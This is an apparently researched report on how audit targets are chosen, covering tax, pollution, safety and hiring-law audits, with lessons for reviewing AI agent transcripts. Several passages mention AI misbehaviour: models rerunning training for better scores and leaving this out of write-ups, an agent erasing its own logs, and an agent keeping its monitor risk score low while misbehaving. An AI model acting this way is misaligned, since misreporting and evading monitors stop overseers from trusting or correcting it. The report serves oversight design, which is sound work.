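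The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed also had trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that the law's loose wording would let bad actors pick favourable evidence. Most employers rent their software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's training data or inspect how the system works. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the auditing company Eticas, includes data requirements, demographic coverage and data reliability among the issues that lawmakers need to address. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who have published audits under the law, argues that a purely mathematical view of bias misses some of its effects.

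In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's review included a recheck similar to the one in Gujarat. The city agency had found one problem among 32 companies, and the Comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports. The city has promised to look for violations more actively.

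### What carries over to AI companies

An auditor may go easier on a client that can choose someone else next time, which is the result most directly relevant to AI companies. These companies choose their outside evaluators and don't have to invite them back, and METR has said that its need for good working relationships affected some of its decisions. METR takes no payment from the companies, which removes one possible source of bias. But Pensamiento and Valdés didn't test what happens when a client chooses an auditor without paying it, so their experiment can't show how much METR's refusal of payment helps.

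The effect may also differ in size for AI. Gujarat's auditors competed heavily on price, while a few specialist organisations evaluate the most advanced AI models, and a report that proved too lenient could damage their reputations. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can give auditors better incentives, but think recent American experience shows that concentration isn't enough without oversight. Random assignment would also be harder for AI than in Gujarat, which had more than 30 audit firms that could all take the same measurements. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business.

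The lessons about missing evidence apply even if AI audits never become as standardised as pollution readings. The antidepressant trials show that a public register of planned AI tests should also record each test's main measure in advance. Otherwise, a company could publish every test and still emphasise whichever score looked best. New York's experience suggests that someone other than the company should decide which systems belong on the register.

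More accurate reports might not change what AI companies do. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were those facing the harshest penalties. An AI company would have a similar reason to change only if a regulator, customers or investors were likely to act on a bad report.

Gujarat's rechecks and accuracy pay depend most on standardised measurement. The colleges rechecked auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods, so a consistent gap was good evidence of false reporting. Two evaluations of an AI model can differ widely without either being wrong, as Gray Swan's results with its two automated attackers did. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with a second team, they might copy its methods.

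Agreeing on a formula doesn't solve this either. Local Law 144 defines the impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1. But Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

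A second team could already recheck some parts of an AI audit by running the same tests on the same version of the model or reading the same transcripts. If one reviewer found no serious faults in 50 transcripts and another found three in the same 50, differences in the sample couldn't explain the gap. They might still disagree about what counts as serious, so they would need to settle that before reading.

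## How do random and targeted audits compare, and can they be combined?

An audit can measure how common faults are, find as many of them as possible, or discourage people from committing them. A method of choosing targets that works well for one of these aims may work badly for another. Public agencies have faced this problem for decades, because they can examine only a small share of the tax returns, building projects and workplaces they oversee. Some choose part of that share at random, which has allowed economists to work out what the audits achieve.

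### Measuring how common faults are

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) carries out two kinds of audit. *Operational audits* are meant to recover unpaid tax, so the agency picks returns that look wrong. *Research audits* are meant to measure how much tax goes unpaid. For these, the agency groups taxpayers by income and the tax credits they claim, picks returns at random within each group, and weights the results to represent the whole country. Examiners check research returns almost line by line but look only at particular issues in operational audits.

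The IRS uses the research audits to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, puts it at an average of $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, or about 15% of the tax owed. Operational audits alone couldn't produce this figure, because they target returns that the IRS suspects, which are unlike the rest.

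Random audits also improve targeted ones. The IRS ranks returns with a score called the Discriminant Function, or DIF, which predicts whether an audit would significantly change the tax owed. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agency trains this score on random research audits and leaves out operational ones. If it used only operational audits instead, and had rarely audited farmers, the score would be based on few farm returns and might rank them all as safe. The agency would then skip farms again the next year, and the data would never reveal the mistake. A random sample would include some farm returns whether or not anyone suspected them.

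Line-by-line audits are expensive, and many of the people audited have done nothing wrong. In the data that Henderson and colleagues used, 53% of random audits turned up less than $200 in extra tax. The IRS cut its random sample from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2017.

A random draw can't correct for faults that examiners fail to notice, so the IRS compares examiners who worked on similar returns, estimates what the best of them would have found, and scales up everyone's results. With this adjustment, the estimated tax lost to individuals' underreported income rises from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so nearly half of the total is tax that no examiner found. GAO reports that IRS officials don't know whether the adjustment is too large or too small. It would be too small if even the best examiners miss certain schemes, and too large if some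 examiners report errors that aren't there. In a pilot, the IRS had specialists review the returns of people with incomes above $30 million, and they generally identified different potential problems than the regular examiners did.

### What the random audits revealed about the targeted ones

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2025), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues found that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't collect data on race, so its selection programs can't use it directly. The researchers studied about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and 780,000 operational audits. They used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black.

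They then measured the gap in two ways. Weighting each return by the estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Fitting a straight line between that probability and the audit rate gives a gap of 1.34 points. The weighting method understates the gap if Black taxpayers are audited more than other people with similar names and neighbourhoods. The straight line overstates it if people with a higher estimated probability are audited more than others of the same race. Elzayn and colleagues found both patterns in North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register, so the true gap probably lies between the two figures. Sampling error is tiny because there are so many returns. The main uncertainty is in the estimates of race, though other ways of estimating it gave similar results.

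The operational audits revealed the gap but couldn't explain it. They record unpaid tax only on the returns that the IRS picked, so nobody can use them to work out whom a different rule would have caught. The researchers therefore used nearly 72,000 research audits from 2010 to 2014. They treated these returns as the whole population and simulated several selection rules, each choosing the same share of returns.

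They focused on people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes, because much of the gap arose among them. The table shows the share of claimants audited in practice and under three simulated rules.

| What the rule looks for | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
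| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Selecting tax returns to find overclaimed credits nearly reproduces the racial gap in audit rates, while selecting them to find all unpaid tax reverses it. Large overclaims often involve a child who doesn't meet the eligibility rules, an error that is more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The largest underpayments come mostly from people who hide business income, who are disproportionately not Black.

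Looking for all unpaid tax would also find more of it, about $10,200 per audited return compared with $6,000. But the IRS spends about $370 on auditing a claimant with substantial business income and $23 on other claimants, so it couldn't switch rules and carry out as many audits on the same budget. The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so Elzayn and colleagues infer what the agency looks for from public documents and from how closely their simulated rule matches the agency's results.

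A risk score can predict accurately and still misdirect auditors, depending on which faults its designers chose to predict. An AI company that scores its transcripts for rude language will read different ones from a company that scores them for broken permissions. A random sample can reveal faults that either score leaves out.

### Finding as many faults as possible

Targeted audits find far more underpayment than random ones. Henderson and colleagues tested this on research audits from 2006 to 2014, again treating them as the whole population. Each year, an algorithm selected 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit and received the results a year later. Random selection recovered $12.7 million over the whole period, while always selecting the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million.

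The score an agency already uses to select audits may not be the best one available. In report 2020-30-056, TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, looked at 1,142 audited returns that showed combined losses of at least $100,000. The average assessment was $53,183, higher than the average for seven of the small-business division's ten field-audit strategies. The division had also found in special projects that such returns were more productive to audit than those chosen by the DIF score, but it still used DIF to select most of its audits.

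For workplace safety, the number of injuries prevented matters more than the number of faults found. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a congressional committee.

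The lottery makes this comparison convincing. If inspectors had gone to the workplaces with the most injuries the previous year, many would have improved anyway, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The study covers only one state. It detected no loss of jobs or sales, but it can't rule out a small one.

But random inspections aren't the most effective use of an inspector's time. The same three economists studied a federal programme that assigned some inspections at random, in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023). Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries on average over the next five years, again a reduction of about 9%. They used machine learning to estimate which workplaces would have benefited most, and calculated that inspecting those could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

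An inspection does the most good at the workplace where it would prevent the most injuries, which may not be the one with the most injuries. If an inspection would prevent two of the 40 injuries expected at a foundry and five of the 20 expected at a warehouse, the inspector should go to the warehouse. Estimating these effects requires some random inspections, because otherwise nobody knows what would have happened without a visit. In practice, though, choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many injuries as choosing those with the largest expected benefit.

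These gains were calculated from past data, not measured in a trial of the new rule. They also depend on whether the lottery results apply to workplaces that were never in it, which Johnson and colleagues examine in an appendix. Firms might also report fewer injuries if they knew a high count would bring an inspector.

### Discouraging faults

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether the prospect of an audit reduces theft in more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects, but officials in some villages learned that an audit was certain. Engineers independently estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken compared their estimates with what the village said it had spent. The share of spending that went missing was eight percentage points lower where an audit was certain.

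Olken also tried getting more villagers to help monitor the projects, but this had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials, according to the working-paper version. One possible reason is that workers know whether they were paid but can't easily tell how much gravel is under a road.

The experiment shows that audits that are certain to happen deter more than rare ones. It provides little evidence about how to choose whom to audit when an agency can't audit everyone, because every village in the group with certain audits was audited.

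Since 2003, a Brazilian federal agency has held public lotteries, as part of an anti-corruption programme, to decide which municipalities it will audit for their use of federal money. Every municipality with up to 500,000 people is eligible, and each has about a 1.3% chance of being chosen in each lottery, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*. A mayor who faces ten lotteries therefore has about a 12% chance of at least one audit.

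In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) used data from 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities (figures from IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*). Some municipalities were audited more than once, so they could test whether an earlier audit had made a difference. Municipalities with a past audit had 8% less corruption afterwards and were 20% more likely to face later legal action.

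This 8% isn't comparable with Olken's eight percentage points. If auditors would normally find 50 violations in a town, an 8% fall means they find 46. In Indonesia, Olken measured the share of a road's budget that disappeared, so a village that would have lost 30% of its road budget would lose 22%.

The Brazilian result measures an audit's effect on the town that receives it. The lottery may also discourage corruption in towns that are never drawn, but every eligible town faces the threat of an audit, so comparing them can't measure that effect. A town that has just been audited can't be audited again until several lotteries have passed. If officials cared only about the chance of another audit, they might behave worse during that time, so the improvement suggests another cause, perhaps the increased risk of prosecution.

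Neither study compared a lottery with targeted audits at the same overall rate. A lottery can select anyone, while targeting raises the risk of an audit for those who look suspicious and lowers it for everyone else. Which method is the stronger deterrent probably depends on how easily people can avoid looking suspicious.

### Doing more than one job at once

The simplest way to combine random and targeted audits is to split the budget between them. The IRS does this with its research and operational audits, and since tax year 2019 it has also split the research sample. A model scores the returns, and the agency draws 1,500 at random within subgroups, so that every return has some chance of being selected. It then picks another 2,500 from the rest because they are likely to produce a large change in tax.

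GAO criticised the IRS for giving up its old sampling method before evaluating the new one, and for setting no targets that would show whether the new one was working. The smaller sample also contains fewer than 500 returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, down from more than 2,500, so estimates for that group will be less certain. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the research division that runs the sampling has since lost staff, including 63 people who worked on AI at least part-time. The IRS also started about 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025, and its audit revenue fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026).

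Henderson and colleagues propose a single lottery in which risky returns have better odds. Their algorithm works in four steps:

1. A model predicts the unpaid tax on each return.
2. The algorithm sorts the returns into groups with similar predictions.
3. It draws a group, with better odds for riskier groups, and then picks a return at random from that group.
4. After the audit, it divides the result by the chance that the return had of selection.

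The last step keeps the estimate of total unpaid tax from being too high or too low on average. A return with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten returns, and one with a one-in-200 chance counts as 200. But a single large underpayment on a return that was unlikely to be selected can push the estimate far too high. In most years the audit selects no such return, and the estimate is somewhat low.

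The table compares this weighted lottery with three other rules in the same simulation. Bias is the average error in the estimate of mean underpayment, and spread is the standard deviation of that estimate across repetitions.

| Rule | Unpaid tax recovered | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
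| Weighted lottery | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |

The last three rules recovered similar amounts, with differences within the margin of error. Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions gave steady estimates that were wrong by about a sixth, because unpaid tax had to be estimated for returns unlike those audited. Making a tenth of the audits random reduced this error by more than half. The weighted lottery almost removed the error, but its estimates varied much more. Henderson and colleagues consider unbiased estimates essential for many public agencies. A manager who only wants to know whether things are getting worse might prefer a steadier estimate, even if it is biased.

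The simulation doesn't include taxpayers who change their behaviour in response to the rule, so it can't show which rule deters best.

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator whose sampling standards appeared earlier, also inspects the work of accounting firms. Its inspectors mostly choose audits they consider more likely to contain errors, for instance where the accounts involve difficult judgments. They choose others at random so that firms can't predict which audits will come up. The PCAOB warns that its selections don't represent all of a firm's work. It therefore uses random selection for deterrence rather than for measurement, as the IRS does.

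### A mixed review of the archive

Suppose a monitor gives each of the 1,000 transcripts in the archive a risk score, and 14 of the 20 faulty transcripts are among the 100 with the highest scores. These numbers are invented, and a real reviewer wouldn't know the faulty counts. The reviewer can still read only 50 transcripts, and randomly draws 40 from the top 100 and 10 from the other 900.

The 40 reads find an average of 5.6 of the 14 faults in the top group, or 40%. Reading 50 transcripts drawn from the whole archive would find 1.0 on average. The chance of finding at least one fault is more than 99.9% with the 40 reads, compared with 64.5% with the 50 drawn from the whole archive.

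The ten other reads will probably find nothing. Only six of those 900 transcripts are faulty, so the chance of hitting one is about 6.5%. A clean result would be compatible with a fault rate of up to about 26%, or some 230 faulty transcripts, by the detection formula given earlier. But the ten reads protect against a monitor that has failed badly. If a third of the low-scoring transcripts were faulty, ten reads would find at least one of them 98% of the time. Any fault they found could also help retrain the monitor, which otherwise learns only about the kinds of transcript it already flags.

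To estimate the total number of faults, the reviewer would count each fault found in the top group as 2.5 and each one found in the rest as 90. Over many reviews, the estimates would average 20, which is the correct total. But a single review would usually give an estimate near 14, or around 100 if one of the ten reads from the rest found a fault.

The table shows how the split affects what the reviewer learns. The typical error is one standard deviation of the estimated total. The last column gives the highest fault rate among the 900 low-scoring transcripts that is still consistent with the reviewer finding no faults in the ones checked.

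| How the reviewer spends 50 reads | Faults found on average | Typical error in the estimated total of 20 | Highest rate still possible among the 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from the whole archive | 1.0 | 19 | about 6% |
| 50 from the top 100 | 7.0 | No estimate for the rest | No limit |
| 40 from the top 100, 10 from the rest | 5.7 | 23 | 26% |
| 20 from the top 100, 30 from the rest | 3.0 | 15 | 10% |

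By reading 20 transcripts from the top group and 30 from the rest, the reviewer finds three times as many faults as with a simple random draw and estimates the total more accurately. Most of the faults are in the top 100 transcripts, and a simple random draw would include only about five of those. The advantage depends on how well the monitor's scores predict faults. If they were no better than chance, the uneven split would make the estimate less accurate than a simple random draw.

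Reading more transcripts outside the top group would strengthen deterrence. An agent that knew what raises its risk score could misbehave in ways that keep the score low. If reviewers read ten of the 900 lower-scoring transcripts, its chance of detection would be one in 90, and by the rule for inspections given earlier, the loss from being caught would have to be more than 89 times the gain to deter it. Reading 30 would lower that multiple to 29, and spreading 50 reads over the whole archive would lower it to 19. So the mixed review finds more of the existing faults but is less able to deter an agent that can keep its score low.

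The study of flaws in agent benchmarks described earlier used a similar split on real AI logs, with a target of 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per set of tasks. If a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts, the 25 unflagged ones in the sample represent 900, or 36 each, so one violation among them would suggest that the scanner had missed about 36.

A reviewer learns much less from a few random reads at the scale of a large AI company. People at Anthropic read about 50 flagged transcripts a week from an internal platform that produces at least 50 million. If they also read ten random unflagged ones a week and found no serious fault in a year, the fault rate could be as high as 0.6%, or nearly 300,000 transcripts a week. The company could have a model read a much larger random sample, but it would then have to estimate how many faults the model misses, as the IRS does with its examiners.

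## When does choosing one's own targets turn scrutiny into justification?

A random sample gives every fault on the list some chance of coming to light. When a company picks its own sample, that chance depends on the company, and four conditions push it towards zero:

1. The selector can tell where the faults lie.
2. The selector gains from a clean result.
3. The selector can leave things out without anyone noticing.
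4. The selector can stop, withdraw or draw again without leaving a trace.

The more fully these conditions hold, the less anyone can learn from a clean result. If all four hold completely, a clean result is no evidence that serious faults are absent, and the review only justifies what the company already wanted to say. This argument combines the theory and audit evidence described so far. No single source states it in this form, and nobody has tested the four conditions together.

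Each condition has some support of its own. In a laboratory experiment, participants with private knowledge of one trial site used it when choosing where to run the trial. In Gujarat, the same audit firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance when plants no longer chose and paid them. Of the antidepressant trials published in journals, 94% appeared positive, compared with 51% of those on the regulator's full list. Two AI models repeated their training runs in search of good scores, then left the number of runs out of their write-ups.

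A review regains some value if any one condition fails. Staff who can't recognise faults can't deliberately avoid them, and staff who gain nothing from a clean result have no reason to. If readers can see that something is missing, or that the company withdrew, they can assume the worst, as the buyer does in Milgrom's model.

One condition can also make up for the absence of another. A company that can't steer the draw and doesn't know where the faults are can still improve its chance of a clean result by quietly discarding bad draws and ordering new ones. Suppose a lottery picks 50 of the archive's 1,000 transcripts. If 20 of the 1,000 are faulty, a single draw misses them all 35.5% of the time. With up to five draws, the chance of at least one clean set is 1 − 0.645^5, or about 89%. A reader who first put the chance of these faults at 50% and knew about the redraws should lower it only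 to 47% after a clean result, compared with 26% after a single draw.

The argument applies only to claims that something bad is absent, not to claims about what an agent is capable of.

### What makes a review a test

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. She calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim.

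The formal definition of severity, which *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* attributes to Mayo and Spanos, has two requirements. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and if the hypothesis were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agreed with it less well. The paper objects that the measure doesn't converge as data accumulate unless its threshold changes with sample size. That matters for statistical theory, but a review that had almost no chance of finding a fault still fails the second requirement.

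If an informed company picks the 50 transcripts itself, the selection meets only the first part of the definition. The transcripts fit the claim that the archive is sound, but they would have fit it even if the claim were false. The lottery would produce evidence against a false claim 64.5% of the time, so it is a real test but not a severe one. The reviewer would have to read about 140 transcripts to raise that to 95%.

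Mayo separates how probable a claim is from how well anyone has tested it. A reader may have good reasons to think a company's agent is safe, and a worthless review neither weakens those reasons nor adds to them.

One of Mayo's examples is a scandal at Duke University, where more than 100 patients signed up for clinical trials held between 2007 and 2010. The trials used a computer model to predict which chemotherapy would suit each patient. Researchers normally check such a model on data they did not use to build it. According to a student who raised concerns, the developers removed more than half the samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept the data for building the model separate from the data for testing it, and found that the model predicted no better than chance. One of its developers dismissed this because they hadn't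 used his method, but his method had little or no ability to show that the model was unreliable.

Selected evidence is easier to interpret if the reader knows the rule behind the selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI risk, illustrates this with a biased coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). The coin favours either heads or tails, landing on the favoured side two-thirds of the time, and each bias is equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them.

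- If the speaker had always planned to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads.
- If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 against.
- If the speaker reports those flips only when the full record makes a heads-favouring coin more than 98% likely, at least eight flips came up heads, and the odds are at least 64 to 1 in favour.

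The speaker uses the same true words in all three cases. Similarly, when a company reports 50 clean transcripts, readers can't interpret that number until they know how the company chose the transcripts.

Yudkowsky also warns against using this point to dismiss any unwelcome argument. Someone who already knows both sides of a case can't assume that other facts are hidden just because one was selected, and that fact still counts as evidence. Readers also have no reason to discount a company's admission of a serious fault because of selection, since a company choosing in its own favour would have left it out.

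### Why nobody has to be dishonest

Someone who chooses what to examine can turn a review into justification without meaning to deceive anyone. Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) compares two people who examine a pair of boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The first is an arguer who works for whichever box's owner pays more. He writes at the bottom of a page that the diamond is in box B, then fills the space above with true facts that favour box B. The second is a curious inquirer, who lists the signs on both boxes before working out a probability. The arguer's conclusion depends on which owner paid more, so it is not evidence of where the diamond is.

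People can do the same to themselves. In another of the essay's examples, a driver hears the brakes squeal, doesn't want to pay for new ones, and looks for reasons the car might not need fixing. The reasons may all be true, but the driver would have found some even if the brakes were about to fail.

In *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), Kunda proposed that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. Being free to choose what to examine makes those justifications easier to construct. A company that wants to believe in its agent can draw on the 980 clean transcripts in the archive.

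Ditto and Lopez published experiments in 1992 on what they called motivated scepticism. In one, participants turned over cards to learn about a student. According to Decision Science News, when they liked the student they kept looking for something nice to say, but when they disliked the student they stopped after a few cards. Participants read the cards correctly, but what they wanted to find affected how long they kept looking.

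Uneven effort of this kind could distort an honest internal review. Suppose a company's staff read a set of transcripts that includes ten with serious faults, and notice eight of them. Because serious faults are unwelcome, they recheck those eight and decide that two are fine after all, perhaps because they conclude the agent had permission. They don't reread the transcripts that seemed clean, so they never find the two they missed. Their report lists six faults instead of ten, and everyone involved believes it. Language models are similarly lenient toward code that appears as their own earlier output, and that probably isn't a deliberate attempt to protect themselves either.

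*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) found that having to answer to someone else can make people either more self-critical or more defensive, so it may not stop them from justifying themselves. The researchers asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition. Some participants believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify their views to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Some wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and others afterwards. Scorers rated the thoughts from 1, for a one-sided view, to 7, for a view that related several considerations to one another in complex ways.

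| Whom participants expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Participants' thinking was most complex when they hadn't yet taken a position and didn't know what their audience believed. Tetlock and colleagues think these participants were trying to anticipate objections. Expecting to defend a position they had already taken made participants' thinking more one-sided. Those who knew the audience's views before taking a position shifted their stated opinions towards those views.

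The differences are modest on a seven-point scale, and complex thinking isn't always accurate. But a company that announces its model is safe and then invites a review resembles the participants who had already taken a position. It might get more self-criticism by asking staff to list the model's weaknesses before it decides whether to launch, without telling them what the eventual reviewers think.

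Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 survey of the wider research on accountability and warn that accountability is no panacea. In some studies it improved people's probability estimates or made them pay more attention to evidence against their views, but in others it made them defensive and more committed to failing decisions. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that "only quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" lead people to think more self-critically. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, which covers 266 experiments, found many desirable effects on individuals but cautioned that the results don't always carry over to public administration. They may not carry over to AI companies either.

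### The case for letting the company choose

A company's staff often know where the worst faults are. An engineer who remembers an agent erasing its own logs can go straight to that transcript, which a random sample of 50 transcripts would very probably miss. When serious faults are rare, random review also wastes most of the experts' scarce time on sound material. In a post on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suspects that outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts relevant to AI risk, with companies reporting the rest.

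Mayo accepts that people making a case for themselves may often properly gather material that supports their position and ignore the rest. A company's argument that its model is safe can be useful even if it is selective in this way, as long as readers don't mistake it for an independent test.

Companies that can refuse a review may also do so if its terms are strict. Suppose ten companies each have a serious problem. Six would accept a lenient review, which finds the problem half the time, and three would accept a strict one, which finds it 90% of the time. The lenient review would uncover three problems on average and the strict one 2.7. If a fourth company accepted the strict review, it would uncover 3.6. Nobody knows the real numbers, but Shlegeris describes a similar trade-off, in which making AI companies easy to compare puts pressure on them to improve but can also give them more to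 lose by sharing private information.

These arguments are much stronger for a company that nominates its most worrying records than for one that nominates its most presentable. Suppose two companies have equally knowledgeable staff and identical archives, each containing 20 faulty transcripts. One gives a reviewer the 50 transcripts that worry its staff most, including 14 of the faulty ones. The other hands over its 50 most polished transcripts, and the reviewer finds nothing. Both companies chose what was reviewed, and both reviews take the same effort, but only the first uses what insiders know to find faults.

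Readers can't easily tell the two apart, because the second company could also describe its selection as the most worrying. One way to check is to draw another 50 transcripts at random from the remaining 950. If the company left all 20 faulty transcripts there, the draw has about a 66% chance of including at least one. If it honestly nominated 14 and overlooked six, the chance is about 28%. A serious fault in the random sample is therefore a reason to question how the company chose its transcripts, but not proof of bad faith.

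### A safeguard for each condition

Letting insiders nominate some targets doesn't require letting them control everything else. Each of the four conditions has a corresponding safeguard.

| What makes the result uninformative | Safeguard | Example from the archive |
|---|---|---|
| The selector can tell where faults lie | An outsider chooses | The company may add transcripts to the outsider's list but not remove any |
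| The selector gains from a clean result | Someone rewards the selector for faults found | Staff earn a bonus when a reviewer confirms a serious fault they nominated |
| The selector can leave things out unseen | The company publishes the frame and counts what nobody examined | The report gives 1,000 runs, 980 surviving transcripts and 50 read |
| The selector can stop, withdraw or redraw without trace | The parties fix the plan in advance and disclose withdrawals | The report lists every draw, including any that the company discarded |

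Letting an outsider choose the targets requires access and time, and it can leave the staff's knowledge unused unless they are allowed to add targets of their own. The outsider can still choose only from existing records, and may not want to find much. A commenter on Shlegeris's post cited Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which the commenter said stayed quiet because it couldn't afford to lose the client. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning, but said that Redwood depends little on official relationships with AI companies.

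Courts deal with biased selection of evidence by letting both sides select, so that someone has a motive to present each piece. Yudkowsky considers two opposed arguers almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but notes that many real problems have more than two sides. A company and its rival might both prefer to avoid a question about a weakness they share.

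Rewards for finding faults produce false alarms, as they did with the critics in debate training, and people can also game them. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing shipping dates and paying early for services, at the firm's expense. Staff paid per fault could likewise report one problem as five, or search where trivial faults are common. Paying only for serious faults that an outsider confirms would help, though someone would have to settle disputes about what is serious. Tetlock and Mellers also warn that individual rewards can make people hoard information, which team rewards may reduce. Even with generous bonuses, the company would still have a reason to want a clean public record, and people would still miss faults they don't understand.

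A company that publishes the frame, the list of everything that could have been examined, still chooses what to examine, so this may be easier to accept than an outside selector. It requires complete records, and the counts may show how heavily the company uses its models. Readers can learn from the counts how much went unexamined, but not what it contained. The counts also omit any activity the company never logged, so someone still has to check the list against another source.

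Reviewers then have to decide how to treat a company that refuses to publish the counts. Shlegeris points out that if reviewers make their best guess about the risk, a company doing surprisingly badly gains by staying silent. If they give a silent company a bad score instead, readers can no longer take the score at face value, and the company can tell its staff that the reviewers have no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies on safety, initially gave Google a poor score on security because the company had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible or useful. Reviewers could instead report the refusal separately from the estimated risk, though this would put less pressure on the company than a bad score.

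Plans fixed in advance make it harder to stop at a convenient moment, but they can also prevent reviewers from following up on what they find. METR's investigation at OpenAI, for example, needed four more days than planned. A plan can allow for such changes if the report records every one. If withdrawals are disclosed, companies can't leave quietly, so some may decline to join. An outsider could at least publish the names of the companies it invited, so that refusals are visible too.

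Even a plan that everyone follows exactly may test very little. Mayo notes that stating a hypothesis in advance doesn't rule out bias, because people still select and interpret the data. Tetlock and Mellers warn that rules about process can decay into rituals for deflecting awkward questions from outsiders. A company could register a plan to read 50 transcripts of routine coding work, carry it out faithfully and publish every count, without examining the work where its agent does damage. Before agreeing to such a plan, a reviewer could hide known faults across the whole transcript archive and see how many following it would uncover.
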